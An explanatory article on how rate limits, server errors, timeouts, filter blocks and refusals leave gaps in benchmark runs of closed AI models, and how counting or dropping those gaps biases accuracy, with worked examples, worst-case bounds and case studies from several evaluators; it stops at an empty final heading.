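# How rate limits, failed queries and refusals bias benchmark comparisons of closed AI models

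## What can happen to a benchmark question sent to a closed model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. An evaluator puts every question to each model, scores the replies and reports the model's accuracy, the share it got right. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. The maker of a closed model does not publish its weights, so the evaluator cannot run it directly. Instead, the evaluator sends each question over the internet to the provider, the company that runs the model, through its API, a paid interface for computer programs.

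Some questions never get a usable answer. The provider may reject the request because too many arrived at once, a safety filter may block it, the reply may break off partway, or the evaluator's program may fail to find the answer in the reply. Models differ in how many and which kinds of questions they lose in these ways, so two accuracy figures in the same table may be based on different sets of questions.

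### From dataset to leaderboard

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks, with 198 graduate-level science questions that have four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, used it to show how many steps it takes to get from a question to a score.

The evaluator's software, known as a harness, first puts the question into a prompt template. One template from OpenAI calls for a final line with the word "Answer" and a letter, while another calls for only the letter. The harness then sends a request that names the model and sets parameters, such as a cap on the length of the reply. The provider checks the request's format and the customer's account and rate limits. If the request passes, the model writes a reply in tokens (words or pieces of words), while a filter may screen the question, the reply or both. When the model stops, the API attaches a short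 code that gives the reason. The harness searches the reply for a letter, compares it with the answer key and records a one or a zero. It then averages these scores over the questions to get the figure for the leaderboard.

A request can fail because of its format alone. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude models up to version 4.5 reject the "adaptive" setting for reasoning before the answer, and models from version 4.7 on generally reject the older setting that it replaced. A script that sends either setting to both generations loses every question on one of them. Evaluators notice and fix a loss that large, but partial losses are easier to miss.

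### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much one customer can send in a given time. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and reaching any one of these limits blocks further requests. Google gives the example of a Gemini limit of 20 requests per minute, under which the 21st request within a minute returns an error, however short the requests were. Google's daily count resets at midnight Pacific time. Anthropic sets separate limits for input and output tokens. According to its *Rate limits* page, the API may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second, so a short burst can fail even when the total for the minute is within the limit.

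Rate limits differ by model. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 100,000 output tokens per minute for the Claude Fable 5 models combined and 400,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a hard science question takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a customer on that tier can run five questions a minute on Fable and twenty on Opus. A harness that sends ten a minute to each will therefore hit the limit only on Fable. Google sets tighter limits on experimental and preview models, which are often the ones people most want to see on a leaderboard.

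Providers also count tokens toward their rate limits differently. For each request, OpenAI counts the cap on the reply or an estimate of the request's own length, whichever is larger. An evaluator who sets a high cap to avoid cutting replies short therefore uses up the allowance faster and can be throttled. Anthropic counts output tokens only if the model produces them, so a high cap does not have this effect.

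Staying under the published limits does not guarantee an answer. OpenAI can return a "slow_down" error when traffic grows too fast, and it advises customers above a million input tokens per minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Google and Anthropic describe their limits as maximums, not guaranteed capacity. The limits apply to a whole project or organisation, so a colleague's job can use part of the allowance during a benchmark run.

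### Error codes, timeouts and retries

When a request fails, the API returns a three-digit HTTP status code, like the web's "404 not found". Codes that begin with 4 mostly indicate a problem with the request or the customer's account, and codes that begin with 5 mostly indicate a problem with the provider's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list the same meanings for most of the codes that matter in a benchmark run.

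| Code | Usual meaning | Does trying again help? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Malformed request or rejected parameter; at Anthropic also a spending limit that the customer set | No |
| 402 | Billing problem (Anthropic) | No |
| 429 | Rate limit; also exhausted credit or a spending cap | Yes for a rate limit, no for money |
| 499 | The caller closed the connection, for instance on its own timeout (Google) | Only with a longer timeout |
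| 500 | Unexpected fault, usually on the provider's servers | Often |
| 503, 529 | Model or service overloaded (529 is Anthropic's code) | Usually, after a wait |
| 504 | The provider ran out of time on the request | Sometimes; a longer time limit or a streamed reply may be needed |

Code 429 causes the most confusion. OpenAI returns it when requests come too fast, but also when an account has no credit left or has reached one of several spending limits, which resending the request does not fix. Anthropic also uses it when a customer reaches their tier's monthly spending cap. Google says that on Google Cloud it can mean either that the customer exceeded a quota or that shared servers were overloaded. An evaluator who logs only "429" cannot tell later whether the account or the provider caused the failure.

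Sometimes a question fails because of a fault in the provider's service. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on Some API Models* (2024) reports that on 17 September 2024 errors rose at about 3:50 pm Pacific time and requests began to recover at 4:30. A benchmark run in those forty minutes could have lost questions that the model would have answered an hour later.

The harness has its own time limit, the client timeout, after which it stops waiting for a reply. Long replies are the most likely to exceed it, and reasoning models tend to give longer replies to hard questions. For long requests, Anthropic recommends streaming, in which the reply arrives piece by piece. Its client library, the ready-made code that programs use to call the API, rejects non-streaming requests that are estimated to take more than ten minutes.

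Client libraries also resend failed requests automatically. Anthropic's does so twice by default, waiting longer each time (exponential backoff). OpenAI advises adding a small random delay so that many failed requests are not all resent at once. Retries can make rate limiting worse, because failed requests still count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit. If the harness makes three attempts through a library that itself makes three, one question can turn into nine requests. If every attempt fails, the question has no output, and the harness's code determines whether it scores zero, is left out of the average or halts the run.

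An evaluator can retry a failed query until it succeeds. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three OpenAI models 50 times each and retried after every temporary error until they got a response. Collecting the complete set of 135,000 responses took two weeks. Retrying works when a server is busy, but it would not get an answer to a question that a filter blocks every time.

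### Replies that contain no answer

Code 200 means that a request succeeded, but a harness may treat it as a sign that an answer arrived. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, refusals from the company's safety classifiers (small models that screen traffic) return code 200 with the stop reason "refusal". An earlier Anthropic page shows such a reply, which broke off after the word "Hello" and carried no explanation. On a multiple-choice question, a harness that checks only for error codes would find no answer letter in this fragment and mark the question wrong. When a reply is streamed, an error can also arrive after the API has returned a 200.

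OpenAI labels these cases differently. Its API marks a reply as incomplete and gives the reason, which may be the content filter or the cap on output tokens. When the model itself declines, the API gives the message a separate type, "refusal". Anthropic's records use the same word for a classifier's intervention, so an evaluator who adds up "refusals" across the two companies is combining two different kinds of event.

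A reasoning model can reach the token cap before it writes an answer, because its hidden reasoning counts toward the cap. *Responses API* (2026), a developer's report on OpenAI's forum, describes replies that reached the cap during reasoning and contained no visible message.

### Six outcomes and what they are evidence of

Every question that an evaluator sends ends in one of six ways.

| Outcome | What comes back | What it mainly reflects |
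|---|---|---|
| Correct | A readable answer that matches the key | The model |
| Wrong | A readable answer that does not match | The model |
| Model refusal | A reply in which the model itself declines | The model, as its maker trained it |
| Provider block | A filter's stop code, perhaps with a fragment of text | The provider's service |
| Unreadable response | An empty or cut-off reply, or text without an answer that the scoring program can extract | The model, the token cap or the extraction rule |
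| Transport failure | An error code, or nothing | The provider's service or the evaluator's software and account |

Xu and Wu also use six categories, but they separate truncated replies from badly formatted ones and have a single category for refusals. For closed models, the distinction between a model refusal and a provider block matters more, because a provider can change its filter without changing the model.

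The failures in the last two rows of the table are hard to attribute to a single cause. A reply may be recorded as having no final letter because the model ignored the instruction, because the evaluator set the maximum reply length too low, or because the search pattern did not allow for bold type. A timeout may occur because the server was slow or because the harness's time limit was too short. The evaluator can often identify the cause from the logs, if they were kept.

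### Two ways to compute accuracy

Write N for the attempted items, all the questions that the evaluator set out to ask, and V for the answered items, those that returned an answer the scoring program could read. The answer rate is r = V/N. If C answers are correct, then

- accuracy over attempted items = C/N, which counts every missing answer as wrong;
- accuracy over answered items = C/V, which leaves missing answers out.

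C/N equals r × C/V, so the two figures are equal when every question got a readable answer, and the difference between them grows as r falls.

In a hypothetical ten-question test, model A answers every question and gets seven right. Model B gives eight readable answers, six of them correct. It refuses one of the other two questions, and the other request fails because the server is overloaded. B scores 6/10 (60%) over attempted questions and 6/8 (75%) over answered questions, while A scores 70% under either method, so the choice of method determines which model ranks higher. Xu and Wu use a mixed rule that drops API errors from the denominator but keeps refusals, cut-off replies and format failures. Under that rule, B would score 6/9 (67%).

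The share of questions that get a readable answer can vary with the model and the task. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) sent 150 mathematics questions to each of three Qwen and two DeepSeek models through hosted services, with replies capped at 2,048 tokens. The Qwen models returned a readable final answer in 398 of 450 cases (88.4%), and the DeepSeek models in 293 of 300 (97.7%). On 150 multiple-choice science questions under the same cap, both families reached 100%. An answer rate therefore applies only to a particular model, task and settings.

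N itself can be misreported. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. If an evaluator counts only the questions that worked as N, without saying so, the answer rate looks perfect and readers can't tell that 23 problems are missing.

### Ability mixed with access

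Statisticians call a comparison confounded when two possible causes vary together, so nobody can tell from the result which one produced it. A score gap between closed models is confounded because it reflects both what the models can do and how reliably the evaluator could reach them. In the small example, B may have scored 60% against A's 70% because B is less capable or because its server was busy. B's two missing answers could have put its score above or below A's.

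Leaving those two questions out of B's score still confounds the comparison, because A had to answer them and they may have been the two hardest in the set. Access also varies between evaluators, depending on the account's tier, the time of the run, the timeout and the number of retries, so two careful laboratories can publish different scores for the same model even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

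### Closed models, local models and rented open models

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on local machines avoids rate limits, exhausted credits and the provider's filters. The model can still refuse, exceed its token cap or answer in a form that the harness cannot parse, and the machine can crash. But the evaluator can rerun a failed question on the same weights as often as necessary.

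Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, though, so many evaluators use them through a third party's API, which brings the transport failures back. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through various hosting companies, it encountered rate-limit errors, ten-minute timeouts, and empty or cut-off replies that had not reached the token cap. Some hosts also enforced a lower cap than they advertised. Epoch AI allowed up to three retries and then scored API errors as failures, which suited a test of the hosts. For its own leaderboard, it makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score, except in pathological cases.

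A comparison of a closed model with an open one may therefore involve API failures on both sides, so an evaluator needs to record how each model was accessed as well as whether its weights are public. When a host fails to return some answers from an open-weight model, the evaluator can try another host, or run the weights locally to find out which failures the host caused. A closed model may be available from a cloud company as well as from its maker, but outsiders can't run it without a provider.

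## How far can missing answers move an accuracy score?

Suppose an evaluator puts the same 200 questions to a closed model and to an open model that runs on the evaluator's own machines. The open model answers all 200 and gets 160 right, or 80%. The closed model gives readable answers to 160 questions and gets 136 right, and the other 40 answers are missing. The closed model scores 85% (136/160) if the evaluator excludes the missing answers, five points above the open model, but 68% (136/200) if the evaluator counts them as wrong, twelve points below it.

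Both figures are calculated correctly, but the size of the error in each depends on how the closed model would have done on the 40 missing questions, which nobody knows.

### The error in each figure

Let a be the accuracy over answered items (here 0.85) and r the answer rate (here 160/200 = 0.8). Let m be the accuracy that the model would have had on the missing items. Its full accuracy, the score it would have had if every question had returned a readable answer, is a weighted average of the two:

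full accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·m

The evaluator knows r and a but not m. Subtracting full accuracy from each of the two reported figures gives its error:

- dropping the missing items: a − [r·a + (1 − r)·m] = (1 − r)(a − m)
- counting them as wrong: r·a − [r·a + (1 − r)·m] = −(1 − r)·m

The second error is never positive, so counting missing answers as wrong can understate full accuracy but never overstate it. Dropping them overstates full accuracy if the model would have done worse on the missing questions than on the ones it answered, and understates it if the model would have done better.

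| Missing questions the closed model would have got right | m | Full accuracy | Error of the 85% figure | Error of the 68% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 68% | +17 points | 0 |
| 10 of 40 | 25% | 73% | +12 | −5 |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 78% | +7 | −10 |
| 24 of 40 | 60% | 80% | +5 | −12 |
| 34 of 40 | 85% | 85% | 0 | −17 |
| 40 of 40 | 100% | 88% | −3 | −20 |

Dropping the missing items gives a smaller error than counting them as wrong whenever m is more than half of a, which here means more than 17 of the 40. But it can still rank the models in the wrong order. If the closed model would have got 20 of the 40 right, its full accuracy would be 78%, below the open model's 80%. Dropping the missing items gives 85%, which is closer to 78% than the 68% from counting them as wrong, but puts the closed model ahead. The closed model would need to get at least 25 of the 40 right to be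 more accurate than the open model.

This analysis assumes that the goal is to measure full accuracy. For a company that wants to know how often its customers will receive a correct answer, 68% is the right number and m is irrelevant, because a blocked answer is worth nothing to those customers. m is also harder to interpret for model refusals, because it describes what the model would have answered if its maker had trained it to comply.

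### When the ranking flips

Take two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ over answered items and answer rates r₁ and r₂. Model 1 leads over answered items if a₁ > a₂. It trails over attempted items if r₁a₁ < r₂a₂. Both hold exactly when

1 < a₁/a₂ < r₂/r₁

The ranking reverses when model 1's relative lead in accuracy is smaller than model 2's relative lead in answer rate. In the example, the closed model's accuracy is 1.06 times the open model's (85/80), while the open model's answer rate is 1.25 times the closed model's (1/0.8). If both models have the same answer rate, both ways of counting give the same order, though that order may still be wrong.

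A close ranking can reverse when far fewer than 20% of answers are missing. If the closed model scores 85% on the questions it answered and the open model scores 80%, counting 12 missing answers out of 200 as wrong puts the closed model behind. If the closed model scored 81%, three missing answers would be enough.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared twelve models on translated mathematics problems, and its published counts show how missing records can reverse the order of two models. Of 2,376 attempted records, 60 were lost to failures in the test software, mostly because the grading model returned an empty form. Five models lost no records, while Qwen2.5-32b lost 28 of its 198. It got 62 of the remaining 170 right (36.5%), ahead of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that got 68 of 198 right (34.3%). If the missing records count as wrong, Qwen's score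 drops to 31.3% and it falls behind. The study was about how models fail and did not rely on this ranking, but the order of the two models on a leaderboard built from these records would depend on whether the missing ones were counted.

### Three kinds of missing data

Whether an evaluator can safely drop missing items depends on why they are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data on that basis, which the textbook introduction *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines in plain terms.

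Data are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of being missing. A short server outage comes close to this if the harness sends the questions in shuffled order, because the outage then removes whichever questions were in the queue. In this case m equals a on average, so dropping the missing items introduces no bias. If 40 of 200 questions were lost at random, accuracy on the other 160 would still typically differ from accuracy on all 200 by a little over one point, due to chance.

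Data are missing at random if the chance of being missing is equal only within groups that the analyst can observe. Suppose that 80 of the 200 questions are about biology and that a safety filter blocks half of them, regardless of whether the model would have answered correctly. The closed model gets 28 of the 40 remaining biology questions right (70%) and 108 of the 120 others (90%), which adds up to the same 136 of 160. Dropping the blocked questions gives 85%, which gives biology too little weight. If the evaluator applies the 70% to all 80 biology questions, the estimate is 56 + 108 = 164 right out of 200, or 82%. Data of this kind therefore need an adjustment, which the evaluator can make using the observed groups.

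Data are missing not at random if, even within such groups, the chance that an answer is missing depends on something the evaluator has not observed, often the missing answer itself. A client timeout can cause this. A model may reason longer on the biology questions it finds harder and run past the time limit, in which case its accuracy on the biology questions it finished overestimates its accuracy on the rest. A filter that screens replies could bias the estimate in the opposite direction if it is more likely to block a detailed, correct description of a laboratory method than a vague, wrong one. Reweighting by subject does not remove either bias.

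Missingness is informative when a question's chance of being missing is related to whether the model would have answered it correctly. Then m differs from a, and dropping the missing questions biases the score. The blocked biology questions made missingness informative until the evaluator adjusted for subject.

An evaluator can partly check which kind of missing data applies. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a run of earlier yes or no verdicts in a conversation changes a model's next verdict, and could not read 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.1%). The unreadable share was 9.7% for items with no earlier verdicts and between 6.3% and 7.4% for items with some. A statistical test ruled out chance as the cause of this difference, so the replies were not missing completely at random. No such test can show that data are missing at random, because that is a claim about answers nobody has seen.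 The economist Charles Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the assumption "non-refutable".

Researchers routinely assume that data are missing at random. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. For API failures, I expect that view to be too strict for a brief outage in a shuffled run, but about right for filters, timeouts and token caps, which all depend on the content or length of the exchange.

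### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who does not want to assume anything about the missing answers can still report a range. The unknown m must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula for full accuracy gives

r·a ≤ full accuracy ≤ r·a + (1 − r)

The closed model's full accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. These limits are called worst-case or Manski bounds, and they can't be narrowed without a further assumption. The lower bound is the accuracy over attempted items, so a leaderboard that counts missing answers as wrong reports the lowest full accuracy consistent with the results. The accuracy over answered items always lies within the bounds.

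The open model's 80% lies within these bounds, so we can't tell from these results which model has the higher accuracy on all 200 questions. If the open model had scored 90%, it would have been ahead whatever the 40 missing answers were.

The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. In the 1950s, statisticians considered using such bounds for surveys with missing answers, but according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran abandoned the idea because the results were often very conservative. The extremes can also be implausible. To reach 88%, the closed model would have to get all 40 missing questions right, even though it got 15% of the others wrong.

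Manski argues that assumptions can narrow the range, but that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions get stronger. An evaluator can therefore add assumptions one at a time and show how much each one narrows the range. If the missing questions are no easier for the model than the answered ones, m is at most 85% and the range becomes 68% to 85%. If the missing questions also have four options each and the model would do at least as well as guessing, m is at least 25% and the range becomes 73% to 85%. The open model's 80% is inside the range even with both assumptions. If the range stays wide after every assumption the evaluator can defend, Manski recommends accepting that the data do not support a stronger conclusion.

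Wide bounds can still show the direction of an effect. Temkit measured an effect of −0.17 standard deviations and then filled in the unreadable replies in the two most extreme ways. The effect ranged from −0.32 to −0.03, so its size is uncertain by a factor of about ten, but it remains negative throughout that range.

### More questions do not narrow the bounds

The width of the bounds is (1 − r), the share of answers that are missing, so adding questions does not narrow the bounds if that share stays the same. If the evaluator extends the benchmark from 200 questions to 2,000 and the provider still blocks a fifth of them, 400 answers are missing and the bounds still run from 68% to 88%.

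Losing 40 of the 200 answers barely changes the sampling error, which arises because the evaluator asked only some of the possible questions and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. For independent questions, the standard error of the accuracy over answered items is √(a(1 − a)/V). In the example that is √(0.85 × 0.15/160), or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way. If all 200 questions had returned answers with the same accuracy, the standard error would have been 2.5 points.

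| Questions | Missing | Worst-case bounds | 95% sampling margin around 85% | Error from dropping if m = 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 68% to 88% | ±5.5 points | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 68% to 88% | ±1.7 | 7.8 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 68% to 88% | ±0.6 | 25 |

The last column grows because the error from dropping unanswered questions stays at seven points while the standard error shrinks. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern for election polls. If the response rate and the link between responding and voting intention stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. A leaderboard that reports 85% ± 0.6 after losing a fifth of its questions precisely estimates accuracy only on the questions that were answered.

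Evaluators can account for both missing answers and sampling error if they extend the bounds by a sampling margin at each end. For the 200-question test, this widens the range from 68%–88% to roughly 62%–92%. A reader who cares only about these 200 questions can ignore the sampling margin but still has to consider the 68%–88% range.

### Effective sample size

The formula for the standard error is for independent answers, but benchmark questions often come in groups, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. For groups of equal size g, it is V divided by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a group are. If the closed model's 160 answered questions came in groups of four with ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size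 would be about 84, and the standard error would rise from 2.8 to 3.9 points.

Such groups are common. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested models on 250 items from only 50 topics, all about the relevance of search results. Temkit's 8,387 measurements came from 63 items and had an effective sample size of about 870.

This correction deals with sampling error only. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng proposed another effective sample size that also takes account of bias from missing data. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, set out the formula behind it. In the notation used here, the error from dropping the missing items is

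a − full accuracy = c × √((1 − r)/r) × σ

where c is the correlation, across all the questions, between returning an answer and being right, and σ is the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong scores. This is the earlier error, (1 − r)(a − m), written in another way. The corresponding effective sample size is approximately r/(1 − r) divided by c².

If the closed model would have answered half of the missing questions correctly, c is about 0.34 and the effective sample size is 35. The 160 answers then estimate full accuracy about as well as 35 randomly chosen questions that all returned answers. The effective sample size would still be 35 for a benchmark of 20,000 questions with the same loss rate, a and m.

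Much weaker correlations matter in very large samples. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the example of surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. As a result, answers from 2.3 million people estimated his support about as accurately as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters who all responded truthfully. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For benchmarks, c, like m, depends on the missing answers, so an evaluator can calculate this effective sample size only for assumed values of c.

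### Repeated runs and blocked questions

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often run a benchmark several times and average the results. According to the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, averaging k runs multiplies the standard error by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), where ρ now measures how alike repeated answers to the same question are. This factor cannot fall below √ρ, however many runs the evaluator adds.

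In a simulation with 200 questions and very little consistency between runs (ρ of about 0.025), running the benchmark five times instead of once cut the width of the 95% interval from 12.7 points to 5.9. On a real benchmark, Indeed's estimates of ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.9, and at the upper end extra runs barely narrow the interval. For the closed model with ρ = 0.5, five runs would reduce the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.2, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 2.0.

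Repeated runs add no information about a question that the provider blocks every time. After five runs of a 200-question benchmark, the evaluator has 800 answers to the same 160 questions and 200 failures on the same 40. The answer rate is still 80%, and the bounds on accuracy are still 20 points apart.

Retries can recover questions lost to a busy server, but not those that a filter always blocks. If 20% of requests fail because the server is busy, and each attempt is independent of the last, 0.8% of questions, or one or two out of 200, are still missing after three attempts. Both kinds of failure look the same in the first run, so the evaluator needs a second attempt or a log of the reasons for failure to tell them apart.

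Some filters block a question on some attempts but not others. If a filter blocks a question nine times out of ten, the chance that the answer is still missing is 73% after three attempts and 35% after ten. The answers that get through may also be unrepresentative. When the filter screens replies, the one it lets through may be shorter or vaguer than the ones it blocked, and so less likely to be correct.

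*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports missing answers that retries did not recover. Claude Fable 5 returned no text for six of 236 questions after three recorded attempts at each, and the records do not fully explain why. In a larger run with 2,131 variants of the questions, Fable failed on 47, and the logs record content filtering every time. Failures in both runs scored zero. The 47 blocked answers make up 2.2% of the variants, so if every variant counts equally, counting them all as correct instead of wrong would raise the score by 2.2 points. That difference would matter in a close ranking but hardly at all otherwise.

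## What do rate limits, timeouts and server errors do to the results?

An evaluator who tests a closed model usually has no failure-free run to compare with, so they can't easily tell how much the lost requests lowered the score. This is easier with open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same weights. If an evaluator sends the same questions to each company, large differences between the scores must come from the service.

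### The same model at different providers

Epoch AI ran this comparison on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss-120b (at three reasoning levels), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2, changing only the provider. To save money, it averaged four runs instead of the 8 to 32 that are usual for this benchmark. It counted questions that still failed after three retries as wrong.

GLM-4.6 was new, and providers served it noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6's scores across 15 providers ranged from around 80% at Together and Fireworks to below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud. Chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points on 198 questions. If a provider served the model as well as Together did but lost some requests, it would have to lose half of them to score 40%.

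Epoch AI traced the low scores to several faults. Fireworks, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow and others returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6 requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Fireworks scored near the top when Epoch AI called it directly, so the route to a provider can affect the score as much as the choice of provider. Mancer and AtlasCloud sent back empty or cut-off replies. Cerebras, Friendly and SiliconFlow stopped replies at a lower token cap than they advertised. A few replies timed out, and occasionally the model repeated itself until it reached the cap. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, which caused no missing answers but made gpt-oss-120b perform the same at all three reasoning levels.

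Epoch AI clears such errors first on its own leaderboard, which would restore the points lost to rate limits. The Bedrock fault would remain, because those requests succeeded.

The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, covers more providers and has a better baseline. The company runs the official weights of six open models on its own hardware and compares each provider's version (an endpoint) with that reference. The index averages three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a very hard academic test) and 25 questions about long documents. An endpoint counts as below the reference if its whole 95% confidence interval is below the reference score. Between 8 October and 4 November 2026, 24 of 103 endpoints met this criterion. If all 103 had matched the reference, two or three would have met it by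 chance.

Only some of the causes produce missing answers:

| Cause | Effect on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on output tokens | Cut off before the model answers | GLM-5.3 on HLE: 7.6% with a 16,384-token cap, 24.8% with 32,000, 63.6% for the reference |
| Request time limit, or a stream that ends early | Missing, mostly where the reasoning is longest | No separate figure |
| Less reasoning at the same setting | Complete, but less often right | GLM-5.3 Flash on HLE: 48.4% and 48.6% at two endpoints, 55.4% for the reference |
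| Wrong format for tool calls | Complete, but fails the test | Muse Spark Open on tool calling: 49.9% and 50.7% at two endpoints, 59.1% for the reference |
| Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) | Complete, usually with no measurable loss | GLM-5.3 Flash: three endpoints with 4-bit weights reached 97% to 104% of the reference |

The confidence interval on the index averages about 4 points either way, so quantization could still lower the score by a point or two undetected. Output caps lower scores far more. At the two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, about half the HLE replies reached the cap before giving an answer.

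Artificial Analysis' Endpoint Accuracy Index probably understates ordinary transport failures. If an endpoint has several runs from the same day, the company uses the one with the fewest errored tasks, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. The 24 endpoints therefore mostly have lasting faults in how they serve the model, and a customer who sends requests at a busy hour may get worse results.

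A low token count can be a sign that an endpoint caps output or shortens reasoning. In the first edition of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the lowest-scoring endpoints for two models produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. Nobody outside the provider can run a reference for a closed model, so a token cap or shortened reasoning in a closed model would look like weaker ability.

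### Errors that end up in the score

SecEval is a set of 2,189 cybersecurity questions whose published settings cap each reply at five tokens, enough for a few letters. Microsoft's Azure cloud service requires a cap of at least 16 tokens for GPT-5.4. When Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran the benchmark as published for *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Azure rejected every request with code 400. The harness stored each error message as a reply and searched it for the letters A to D. The letters it found matched the answer key by chance on about seven questions, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. It scored 81.4% when the researchers raised the cap to 16 tokens.

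Most evaluators would look into a score of 0.3%, which is worse than guessing, but partial failures can produce a believable score. *The Phantom Failure* (Bob, 2026), a blog post about programming tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 15 of 32 (47%) while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 25 of 30 (83%). The error log showed that the account had run short of credit and that OpenRouter had rejected every request from test 18 onwards with code 402. According to one error message, the request asked for up to 65,536 tokens when the balance covered only 64,724. Bob had first suspected that the stronger model gave up early on difficult tasks.

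Sonnet passed 15 of the 17 tests that ran, or 88%, which is too little evidence for Bob's conclusion that it outperformed Haiku after all. With 15 tests missing, Sonnet's pass rate on all 32 could be anywhere from 47% to 94%, which includes Haiku's 83%. The missing tests were also the last 15 in the list, which may have been harder or easier than the first 17.

Requests can also fail during grading, because many benchmarks use a second model to grade the answers and that model has its own rate limits. In one run for *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026), the grading model hit its limit and the script silently recorded a default score of 0.5 until the researchers noticed. A default like this pulls every system's average towards 0.5. If two systems would average 0.9 and 0.7 with proper grading, but a fifth of the grades are defaults, they get 0.82 and 0.66, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to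 0.16. The researchers now limit the script to 45 requests a minute and retry after rate-limit errors.

### Timeouts remove the harder questions

A rate limit affects whichever requests arrive after the limit is reached. A timeout removes long replies, which mostly belong to hard questions, so easy questions are overrepresented among the remaining answers.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs benchmarks of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 100 puzzles in its ARC-AGI-1 set. At high reasoning effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of them and o4-mini to 29, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The answers that came back first were right more often than later ones. The puzzles with no answer also tended to be ones that models at lower effort failed. ARC Prize judged the answered puzzles unrepresentative, so it published the figures for transparency but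 kept both runs off its leaderboard.

It later published full scores for both models in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Missing answers rarely become available afterwards, and here they show how far off each way of counting was.

| ARC-AGI-1 at high effort | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered in the first test | 37 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Accuracy over answered items | 82% | 89% |
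| Accuracy over attempted items | 30% | 26% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 93% | 26% to 97% |
| Full score published later | 60.8% | 58.7% |
| Implied accuracy on the missing puzzles | 48% | 46% |

The last row uses the formula for full accuracy and assumes that the later run would have scored the same as the first on the puzzles that the first one answered. Dropping the missing puzzles overstated o3's accuracy by 21 points and o4-mini's by 30. Counting them as wrong understated o3's by about 31 points and o4-mini's by about 33. Dropping them also put o4-mini seven points ahead of o3, which leads by two in the full results. A two-point gap on 100 puzzles is well within sampling error, so the full results suggest that the models were about equal and that the timeouts caused o4-mini's seven-point lead.

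By contrast, ARC Prize listed a result for its o3-medium run, which returned 93 of 100 answers. It scored the seven missing answers as wrong, which gave 53%. If all seven had been correct, the score would have been 60%, so the range is narrow enough to be useful.

Time limits still cause gaps of this size. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 closed models engineering problems, including some with loads the structure could not carry, which the models should have rejected. Of 20 impossible steel beam designs, Gemini 4 Argon rejected three, accepted two and gave no answer on fifteen. Ten of the fifteen unanswered calls reached a 45-minute time limit, and the other five ended after repeated errors in the harness.

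Yang and Wang count a missing answer as a failure to reject, which gives Gemini 4 Argon a rejection rate of 15%. It rejected three of the five beams it gave an answer for (60%), and the worst-case bounds are 15% if all the missing answers are counted as failures and 90% if all are counted as rejections. Claude Opus 5 answered every time and rejected one of 20 beams (5%), which shows that it accepts impossible beams. Gemini's 15% could mean either that it would accept them or that it needed more than 45 minutes to reject them.

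### Which retries are safe?

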